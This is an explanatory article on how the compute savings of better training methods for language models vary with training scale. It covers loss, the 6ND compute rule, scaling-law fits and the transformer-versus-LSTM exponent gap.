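# Why the compute savings from better training algorithms change with training scale

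## Training compute, loss and the compute multiplier

A compute multiplier expresses how much computation a better training method saves. If a new way of training an AI model reaches the same performance as an older way with half the computation, its compute multiplier is 2. Researchers use the multiplier to compare inventions as different as a new network design and a cleaner dataset, and forecasters use it to separate progress in methods from growth in spending on chips. For some methods, the multiplier is about the same in small and large training runs. For others, it rises or falls as the run gets bigger, and a method that performs better than an alternative at one size can perform worse at another. This matters because developers choose their methods in small runs before paying for large ones.

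### Loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the actual next token, so a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

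The same model would get a different loss on another dataset, or if the text were split into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure as a common standard for AI developers and published OpenAI's values. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, but that it helps forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends.

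Cotra and Denain found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A chart of loss against date doesn't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger training runs. Raschka wished for a chart of the same losses against training compute, which is the kind of chart researchers use to read off compute multipliers.

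### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training procedure works backwards through the network to find how the parameter should change. With N parameters and D tokens this gives

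C ≈ 6ND

Training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The rule is an approximation for dense transformers, the standard design, in which every token passes through the whole network. Papers also differ in which parameters they count in N. *LeRoPE* (2026), a study of how models keep track of word order, leaves out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This choice affects small experiments more than large ones, because the table holds a modest share of the parameters in a billion-parameter model but can hold nearly all of them in a tiny one. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 32 numbers per token, the table alone has 1.6 million parameters.

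A frontier run is a training run whose compute is at or near the largest in use at the time. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Because he said only "most", the largest models could have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) observed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses nearly a million times the compute of the billion-parameter example.

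Compute determines the cost of a training run. How much a given amount of compute lowers the loss depends on the training method and the hyperparameters, which are the settings researchers choose before training starts. Common examples are the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step).

### Scaling laws

When researchers train one kind of model at many sizes and plot the best loss for each amount of compute, the points fall close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, most simply

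L(C) = E + A / C^α

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The coefficient A sets how high the curve sits above E, and the exponent α sets how fast the curve falls towards E.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) fitted this formula to small transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and got E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the formula gives a loss of 4.70, of which 2.80 is reducible, meaning above the floor E. At 10¹⁷ FLOP the reducible loss is 2.26. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19 percent, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

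The floor belongs to the data and should be the same for every model, but researchers can only estimate it, by fitting. Gundlach and colleagues list earlier estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of web text. They also use a second form of the law, from the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that the field knows as Chinchilla, which keeps parameters and tokens apart:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

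The billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.58, which is the floor of 1.69 plus 0.35 from the limited number of parameters and 0.54 from the limited amount of text.

### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the training compute an old method needs to reach a certain loss, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹, the multiplier is 2. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) explains that on a chart of performance against compute, the new method's curve lies to the left of the old one by that factor. Many papers call the same quantity the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated it by looking for pairs in which a smaller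 model with some enhancement beat a larger model without it, then using the difference in their training compute to calculate the gain.

Two runs almost never reach the same loss, so researchers interpolate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares optimizers (the rules that turn errors into parameter changes), takes the baseline's losses at a series of compute budgets and joins them with straight lines. The compute at which the joined line reaches the new optimizer's loss is what the baseline would have needed to match it. *LeRoPE* does much the same and warns that straight lines across wide gaps overestimate the multiplier. The true curve lies below the line, so the baseline seems to need more compute than it does.

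Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, doubling the compute from 10¹⁷ FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.14, or 3.4 percent. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) puts the random variation between runs with identical settings at about 0.1 percent of the loss. If the same noise applied to this curve, it would correspond to about 2 percent of compute, and a multiplier of 1.02 would be indistinguishable from chance.

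The compute multiplier also depends on how performance is measured. In the study of pretraining data and target tasks, one filter for web text had a multiplier of 10.2 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Most measurements in the literature on scale use loss on a fixed text, which partly avoids this problem.

Researchers use an ablation to find out what one part of a training method contributes. They remove the part, or put an older one back, and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching a 3.6-million-parameter transformer back to an older activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) multiplied the compute it needed by 1.17.

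### From a number to a function

Each of these multipliers comes from one point on the curve. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define a gain function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A compute multiplier is the value of f at one stated scale. In the example above, f(10²⁰) = 2. If f(10²²) is also 2, the new method needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a 10²² FLOP run of the old one. If f(10²²) is 4, it needs 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

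A gain is scale-invariant if f is about the same at every compute level tested, and scale-dependent if f rises or falls as compute grows. For a scale-dependent gain, the value of f at a given compute level depends on which method's compute is meant. C here is the old method's compute, while *LeRoPE* and the optimizer study both start from the new method's. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's loss, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and f is undefined at that loss.

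Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls an advance compute-independent if its benefits show up in small models and then "continue or accelerate" with scale, and compute-dependent if they appear only at high compute. A method with a compute multiplier of 2 in small runs and 10 in large ones is therefore compute-independent in Josephson's sense, but scale-dependent in the sense of the gain function. Josephson's terms are useful for judging whether a small test would have revealed an advance at all, while the gain function shows how inaccurate the small test's result will be at larger scales.

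A compute multiplier can also depend on the training data. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tests a modified transformer that increases the compute needed when unique training text is scarce and reduces it when that text is plentiful. Its multiplier reached 1.91 in a model of 60 million parameters with 400 unique tokens per parameter. Larger runs usually differ from smaller ones in both data and compute, so a change in the multiplier caused by data can look like an effect of compute alone.

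### Why people want one number

A single multiplier expresses gains from algorithms and hardware in the same unit. *Compute Multipliers* (2023), a blog post that helped explain the term, compares a 20 percent gain in efficiency to having 20 percent more GPUs, the chips that do the training. At $25,000 a chip, a 5 percent gain saves a company with 4,000 chips $5 million. The algorithmic gain may even be worth more than the equivalent hardware, because communication between chips reduces the benefit of adding more. Forecasters use the term "effective compute" for physical compute times the multiplier from better methods. A company that buys three times the chips and finds a method worth a factor of 2 has six times the effective compute.

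The multiplier is also useful for testing ideas at small scale. A laboratory with fifty ideas cannot afford fifty frontier runs, but it can try each idea in a small model at a fixed compute budget, rank the ideas by multiplier, and use the best ones in the large run. The blog post urges every researcher with a new architecture, dataset or optimizer to make this comparison.

Both uses depend on the assumption that the multiplier from a small run also holds in a large one. The blog post includes this in its definition, counting a discovery as a compute multiplier only if it improves efficiency "across all model scales". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same assumption when he illustrates a multiplier of 2 as cutting the cost of a $10 million result to $5 million and that of a $100 million result to $50 million. He reports that frontier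 companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10, but he doesn't give the training scale for any of them.

Forecasting models also assume that better algorithms help every training run by the same factor. In the conventional equation, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out, capability equals the quality of algorithms times training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a constant multiplier for simplicity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and algorithmic progress can raise the line but not steepen it. The people who build these models mostly know that these are modelling choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the pace of algorithmic progress, warns that the benefit of an innovation depends on model scale and that its own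 estimates do not apply to small compute budgets.

The assumption may have to hold across a very wide range of compute. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained took on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a billionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading laboratories also have to extrapolate, but from much larger experiments, which Josephson says run on dozens or hundreds of modern chips.

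### Four patterns

Some gains grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. A change whose gain grows may even hurt small models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested changes that hurt their smallest models but matched the baseline as the models got bigger. Other gains stay constant, so small-scale tests can predict them at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues put most of the smaller refinements to the transformer since 2017 in this group.

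A method's compute multiplier can also shrink as training scale grows. It might fall from 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 1.2 at 10²⁴, where the method would still save compute, but less than a rival whose multiplier stayed at 1.5. Data filters and some new optimizers are probably the main examples.

Uneven tuning can also make the multiplier appear to change with scale. If researchers tune the new method's learning rate at every model size but keep the old method at the rate that suited its smallest model, the old method falls further behind as the models grow. The multiplier then rises because of the tuning, not the methods. Weak tuning has misled researchers before. They long considered SGD, the simplest optimizer, inherently worse for transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues say better tuning might also change their LSTM results, since they found very little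 earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and could not search the settings exhaustively at every size.

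## How exponents, coefficients and loss floors make a multiplier change

The scaling laws of two methods determine the gain function between them. Suppose the old method (1) and the new method (2) each follow a simple scaling law with the same irreducible loss E:

L₁(C) = E + a₁ C^(−α₁)

L₂(C) = E + a₂ C^(−α₂)

If the old method spends C, some smaller or larger amount C′ gives the new method the same loss. Setting the two losses equal cancels E and leaves

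a₁ C^(−α₁) = a₂ C′^(−α₂)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (a₂/a₁)^(1/α₂) × C^(α₁/α₂). The gain function is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant, (a₁/a₂)^(1/α). A small cut in the coefficient can then save a lot of compute. With α = 0.093, lowering the coefficient by 5 percent gives a multiplier of 1.74 at any training scale.

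If the new curve is steeper, f grows as a power of C, which is a straight line with slope 1 − α₁/α₂ on logarithmic axes. Even a small difference between the exponents can matter. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that gains extra layers partway through training. Its multiplier over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰, which corresponds to an exponent only about 4 percent larger. For comparison, they also trained a standard transformer with more layers, and its multiplier stayed flat at about 1.08.

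The crossover point is where f = 1:

C× = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁))

The method with the larger exponent is better above this compute level and worse below it. If two methods have equal exponents but different coefficients, their loss curves never cross.

### An example with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a curve to LSTMs, with the same floor of 1.9 as for their transformers. They got a₁ = 39.7 and α₁ = 0.067, against a₂ = 86.2 and α₂ = 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer has the larger coefficient even though it is the better method. The coefficient is the reducible loss that the curve would give at 1 FLOP, where nobody trains anything, and the steeper curve happens to start higher there. Comparing coefficients is therefore misleading unless the exponents match. Putting the numbers into the formula gives

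f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, f is about 7, and it grows by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It reaches about 365 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the compute budget for 2023. Their largest runs used roughly a hundred thousand times less compute, so the 365 is an extrapolation.

The crossover point is at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP. This is also an extrapolation, but downwards, since the fits only use runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP or more. The smallest transformer in the study, with 1.6 million parameters, would reach 9 × 10¹² FLOP after less than a million tokens, when it has barely begun to learn. In practice, the transformer was ahead at every scale anyone would use.

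The figure of 365 takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the LSTM's budget. If it is the transformer's budget instead, the formula becomes

(a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) × C′^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

and the same fits give about 3,600.

| Budget (FLOP) | Multiplier if this is the LSTM's budget | Multiplier if this is the transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7.1 | 15 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

Both columns are correct, but they compare the methods at different losses. An LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of 3.21, which a transformer could match with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach 2.66, and an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that. The two conventions agree when the gain is constant, but when it grows, a multiplier is ambiguous unless its author states which method's budget it refers to.

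Gundlach and colleagues define f by the old method's compute, but their historical estimate seems to use the new method's compute. They attribute a factor of 1,309 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to replacing LSTMs with transformers of roughly the 2017 design and to balancing parameters and data well. Their fit for that older transformer (a = 74.9, α = 0.089) gives a factor of about 1,400 if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute, and about 230 if it is the LSTM's.

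### Why small exponents magnify errors

How much a small error in a measured loss distorts the multiplier depends on the exponent. For a pure power law without a floor, the relation is

dC/C = −(1/α) × dL/L

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* gives the example of an exponent of 0.05, at which a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in compute. (The formula is exact only for tiny changes. The full calculation gives nearly 50 percent.)

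When the loss has a floor E, compute reduces only the part above it, so L − E replaces L in the denominator. On the transformer curve above, a 2 percent reduction in loss is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and by 2.2 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, because the floor makes up 46 percent of the loss at the smaller scale and 72 percent at the larger one. The same percentage error in the loss therefore distorts the multiplier more in a larger run.

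Errors in the exponents matter even more, because extrapolation compounds them. Gundlach and colleagues published their exponents to three decimal places. Even if the coefficients stay as published, rounding alone means that the 365 could be anywhere from about 220 to 610, and the 3,600 from 1,600 to 8,200. The crossover point could be anywhere from 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP.

These ranges are somewhat too wide, because refitting the curves with a different exponent would also change the coefficient. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction and recalculated their estimate of all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, originally a factor of 3,360. With the coefficients fixed, the estimate ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that calculation pivots the curve around 1 FLOP, so it no longer passes through the measured losses. When they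 instead kept the curve at its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the range was 485 to 35,860. The top of that range is still more than 70 times the bottom, and better tuning of the LSTMs could plausibly change the exponent gap by 25 percent.

### Gains in parameters, data or the floor

The simple law hides where a gain comes from. The Chinchilla form of the law separates the sources:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

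Suppose a new method lowers only A, the coefficient of the parameter term, from A₁ to A₂. This has the same effect as giving the model (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) times as many parameters without using more compute. If researchers split compute optimally between parameters and data, this factor is also the compute multiplier, and it is the same at every scale. With the published Chinchilla exponents, a 10 percent cut in A gives a multiplier of 1.36. Lowering only B, the coefficient of the data term, has the same effect as training on more tokens, and a 10 percent cut gives a multiplier of (1/0.9)^(1/0.28), or 1.46.

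A change in either exponent makes the multiplier depend on scale. Under the optimal split, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with the exponent αβ/(α + β), which is 0.154 for the Chinchilla values. Raising α from 0.34 to 0.36 increases this exponent to 0.158, so the multiplier grows by about 6 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, even though the data term is unchanged.

These results depend on splitting compute optimally between parameters and tokens. If the model is fixed at one billion parameters, extra compute can only go toward more tokens. The 10 percent cut in B is still worth a factor of 1.46 for any amount of text, but the multiplier for the 10 percent cut in A, which is constant under the optimal split, now rises with the number of tokens. If the new model trains on 20 billion tokens, the old one needs 1.28 times as many to match it. At a trillion tokens the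 old one needs 2.2 times as many, and beyond about 330 trillion no amount of text is enough, because the old model's limited size holds its loss above the new model's.

A change in the floor can look like a change in the exponent. If a new method lowered the transformer curve's floor, E, from 1.9 to 1.85 and left the coefficient and exponent unchanged, the multiplier would be 1.2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2.0 at 1.3 × 10²² and 4.6 at 10²⁶, measured by the old method's budget. Someone who fitted both curves with a shared floor of 1.9 would conclude that the new method has a steeper curve. Chen and colleagues use a shared floor, which they fitted on the standard transformer. This is reasonable for models that are trained on the same text and evaluated on the same test, but any real difference in floors would appear in the fitted exponents.

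When the floors differ, the gain function is also undefined for some losses, in this example those below 1.9. Even the new method would need more than 10³⁴ FLOP to reach a loss that low, so the undefined region doesn't matter in practice here, and researchers would instead notice the growing multiplier.

With noisy data the problem can arise much sooner. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs, some with random errors added to the translations. Their fitted curves level off at a loss of about 0.87 for clean data and about 1.98 for noisy translations. For a model of that size, no amount of the noisy data can replace the clean data below a loss of 1.98. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether a larger model could overcome the noise.

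### Can a better method change the exponent?

Most theories trace the exponent to the data. In one group of theories, text contains many separate skills or facts, some much more common than others, and a model learns the most common ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill contributes to the loss in proportion to k^−(1+s). A model that has learned the first n skills then has a remaining loss roughly proportional to n^−s. A better architecture might learn twice as many skills with the same number of parameters, which is a constant-factor gain, but it would not change s, because s is a property of the text.

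Other theories treat the data as points on a surface with d dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so learning is slow when d is large. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) describes the resulting exponent as of order 1/d, and notes that it seems not to depend on network size once the network is large enough. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues developed one such theory. Bansal and colleagues point out that, if it is right, the architecture changes they tested must leave the surface unchanged.

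The experimental case for this view goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained LSTMs and a quite different recurrent network on growing portions of a billion-word dataset. Loss fell with the amount of data at almost exactly the same rate for both, with an exponent of 0.0656. In models that predict text one character at a time, replacing the optimizer SGD with Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5 percent but hardly changed the exponent (0.0936 for SGD, 0.0954 for Adam). Bansal and colleagues found that a single data exponent of 0.285 fitted a standard translation transformer, a decoder-only transformer and a hybrid containing an LSTM. By their fit, the hybrid needs about 8 percent more data than the standard transformer to reach any given loss, as long as data is the bottleneck. The exponent did change, from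 about 0.28 to 0.19, when the source sentences had been machine-translated by another model.

This is good evidence that the exponent comes mostly from the data, but it does not establish that compute multipliers are constant. Hestness and colleagues measured loss against the amount of data, D, not against compute, and the best model size also grows with D. For the character models, it grew as D^0.78 with SGD and as D^0.92 with Adam. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, loss falls with compute with an exponent of about 0.053 for SGD and 0.050 for Adam. Taken at face value, that difference would shrink Adam's compute multiplier by about 12 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, even though the two data exponents are nearly equal.

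A shared exponent can also fit several curves well and still hide a small difference, such as the 4 percent difference that Chen and colleagues found. The same caution applies to a scaling law in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), which treats the differences between AdamW (the usual optimizer for language models), Muon (a newer rival) and three others as constant factors on shared exponents. This formula assumes that the compute savings don't change with scale, so it can't show whether they do.

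Chen and colleagues argue that architecture changes the exponent, and that earlier studies missed this because they did not tune each architecture separately as it grew. Besides adding layers during training, they tried a small operation that rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an earlier block. This operation adds no parameters, and its multiplier rose from 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25 at 10²⁰. When they reused the standard transformer's settings, the improvement in the exponent disappeared.

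They also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with the method that adds layers, using eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit their curve. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction, which supports the new method's curve, but their multiplier of 1.8 at that scale still relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites similar evidence from outside language, a study of neural force fields, which model the forces between atoms. In that study, building the right physical symmetries into the network changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

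### An experiment on optimizers

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) report a much larger effect in a much simpler setting: random-feature regression, a toy model for studying scaling laws. Each input has 1,000 independent directions, and direction i has variance i^−(1+s), so the larger s is, the more the first few directions dominate. The input passes through N fixed random units, and training adjusts only the N weights that combine their outputs. The network learns to reproduce the output of another fixed network. Ramani and Jain varied N from 25 to 5,000 and fitted the loss against N for the five largest sizes.

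At s = 1, which they consider typical of natural language, plain gradient descent had an exponent of 0.118 ± 0.066. The natural gradient, which corrects for the differences in variance, had 0.314 ± 0.023. A simplified Muon reached 0.308 and a simplified AdamW 0.163. Since AdamW is the usual choice for language models, the more relevant comparison is 0.31 against 0.16.

The mechanism is easy to follow. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance λᵢ. After T steps of size η it has learned the fraction

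1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^T

If the directions inside the network have the same variances as those of the input, gradient descent with s = 1, 2,000 steps and Ramani and Jain's step size learns practically all of the 10th direction, 26 percent of the 100th and 0.3 percent of the 1,000th. The natural gradient learns every direction at the same speed. The Muon stand-in replaces each variance with its square root, which only narrows the differences in speed but is enough to learn 95 percent of the 1,000th direction. A larger network can represent more directions, but gradient descent leaves most of the additional ones unlearned, so its loss falls more slowly as N grows. At s = 0.25 the variances are more even, so there is less to correct, and the gap between the exponents was only 0.055.

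Part of this gap exists because gradient descent had not converged when training stopped. At s = 1 and N = 5,000, its loss was still about 86 percent above the best that the same network could achieve. With unlimited steps, it would approach that best loss too, and its disadvantage would disappear. Ramani and Jain acknowledge this and describe their exponents as results for a finite training budget. Language models also have finite budgets, but larger ones normally train for longer, whereas every network here trained for 2,000 steps. The exponents also relate loss to the number of parameters and leave out the extra computation per step that the better optimizers need.

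Ramani and Jain doubt that their result carries over to language models. A real network learns its internal features instead of keeping them fixed, which may make the variances more equal without help from the optimizer. They also cite measurements on language models in which Muon's speed-up shrank as the models grew, whereas a lasting gain in the exponent would make it increase. Their best guess is that the gain is real at moderate scale and then fades, "possibly to zero".

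Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models depend little on the details of the data or architecture. They say that general features of these models, such as the softmax (the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities), make the loss fall as D^(−1/3) and N^(−1/3), and therefore as C^(−1/6) under the optimal split. If so, better methods change only the coefficients, and every multiplier is constant. Chen and colleagues measured a multiplier that grew between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, which contradicts this unless the growth levels off in larger runs.

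Liu and Gore's hypothesis fits the published losses of several model families well once they exclude the runs with too little training. They suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training and settle at the general values later. If so, the LSTM example's exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, which come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, may describe only the early stage, and the multiplier of 365 could be far off.

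## Transformers against LSTMs: a gain that grows

The multiplier of 365 between LSTMs and transformers comes from experiments on small models. The gap could widen with compute because of how each network stores earlier text.

### How the two networks store text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time. Each layer carries a fixed-size memory, stored as two lists of numbers, from one token to the next. For each token, the layer computes three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate sets how much of each old memory value stays, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes on. Earlier text can influence a prediction only through this memory.

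A transformer keeps a separate record of every token. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the result. The model can therefore use a name from 500 tokens back as easily as the previous word, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

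The difference in memory is large even in tiny models. After 128 tokens, a transformer layer that uses 256 numbers per token holds 65,536 numbers in its keys and values. An LSTM layer of the same width holds 512, however long the text is. By the count in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), an LSTM layer with u units has 4u(2u + 1) parameters, or about 8u², but its memory has only 2u numbers, so widening the layer enough to quadruple its parameters only doubles its memory.

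This could make the LSTM's disadvantage grow with scale. A small model mostly learns common words and short phrases, which depend on the last few tokens. A larger model has already learned those patterns, so more of its remaining errors involve details from further back, which an LSTM may no longer have in memory.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found some support for this. They trained both kinds of network on web text in sequences of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at each position. The LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on early tokens but fell behind on later ones. The loss also dropped more steeply from early to late positions in larger transformers, so they gained more from a long context. Because the comparison matched the networks by number of parameters rather than compute, it doesn't give a compute multiplier.

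Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly in *Olmo Hybrid*. They used a modern recurrent network which, like the LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. They gave it short programs that store a list of bits and then look one up, and the network had to give the value of that bit. Guessing would be right half the time. The recurrent network was right 83 percent of the time with 64 bits and 68 percent with 128, while a transformer stayed nearly perfect.

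Transformers have another advantage that a compute multiplier measured in FLOP doesn't count. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* explains that an LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. This uses more of the chips' capacity and shortens training even when the number of operations is the same.

### The scaling experiment

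Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text. They cut the text into sequences of 128 tokens and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that every run would last long enough to reach its architecture's best loss for the compute used. The transformers had modern components, while the LSTMs had one layer and mostly followed a strong 2017 recipe, but without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In a test on a small LSTM, dropout raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

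They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs, using 5 percent of the compute-optimal number of tokens per run, and estimated the best rate by fitting a parabola to the losses. They then fitted a power law relating the best rate to model size and used it to set the learning rate for every full run.

The resulting exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a reducible loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute in use in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gave a factor of about 77. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave larger extrapolated figures, including the factor of 91 for 2017 that appears in Forethought's *Notes on Implications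 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

All three factors come from the fitted curves. At a loss of 5.3, the individual training curves give a factor of 5.9 instead of 7.9. The factor of 29 already involves some extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the fitted curve puts its reducible loss at about 2.9. An LSTM would need roughly eight times as much compute to reach 2.5.

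*Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses translation results published in 2017 as a rough check. In one comparison, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. In another, a larger transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP matched a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, about 52 times as much. At the older systems' budgets, the curves from Gundlach and colleagues give multipliers of about 87 and 190. The comparison is loose because the system that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP was a group of convolutional networks, not an LSTM, and the 2017 transformers lacked later improvements. But it suggests that the transformer's real advantage over its strongest rivals was smaller than the fitted curves imply.

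### How reliable is the exponent gap?

Gundlach and colleagues report a small statistical error in the exponents, with 95 percent confidence intervals of at most ±0.001, and changing the assumed floor from 1.6 to 2.2 makes little difference to them. They expect tuning and data to matter more. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent made their estimate of all progress vary more than 70-fold. If the same change falls entirely on the LSTM's exponent and the curve keeps its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, that exponent would be between about 0.061 and 0.074, and the multiplier would be between about 140 and 980 instead of 365.

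Several features of the experiment could plausibly shift the exponent by that much. The short sequences, of 128 tokens, probably favoured the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers late in a 1,024-token context, and most of that disadvantage appears after the first 128 tokens. The gap might be larger with longer sequences.

Other choices probably hurt the LSTM. Training worked backwards through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it hard for the model to learn what to keep in memory for longer than that. The learning-rate tests also stopped at a width of 256, while the LSTMs went up to 384, so the learning rates of the widest LSTMs are extrapolated. These models strongly influence the slope of the curve.

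The choice of a single layer is harder to judge. Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. This supports using one layer in small models, as do Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, in which LSTMs worked best with about one layer per 256 units of width. But by that rule, an LSTM with a width of 2,048 should have about eight layers. The extrapolation to 2023 compute therefore extends the one-layer curve to sizes at which LSTMs would normally have more layers.

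Most of the parameters in these LSTMs are also outside the recurrent layer. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embedding table holds 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, compared with less than half of the largest transformer's. The same table serves as the output layer, so it uses most of the LSTM's compute too. A one-layer LSTM would need a width of more than 6,000 before its recurrent layer had more parameters than the table. The measured exponent of 0.067 therefore describes LSTMs whose output layer uses most of the compute, and it could change once the recurrent layer uses most of it instead.

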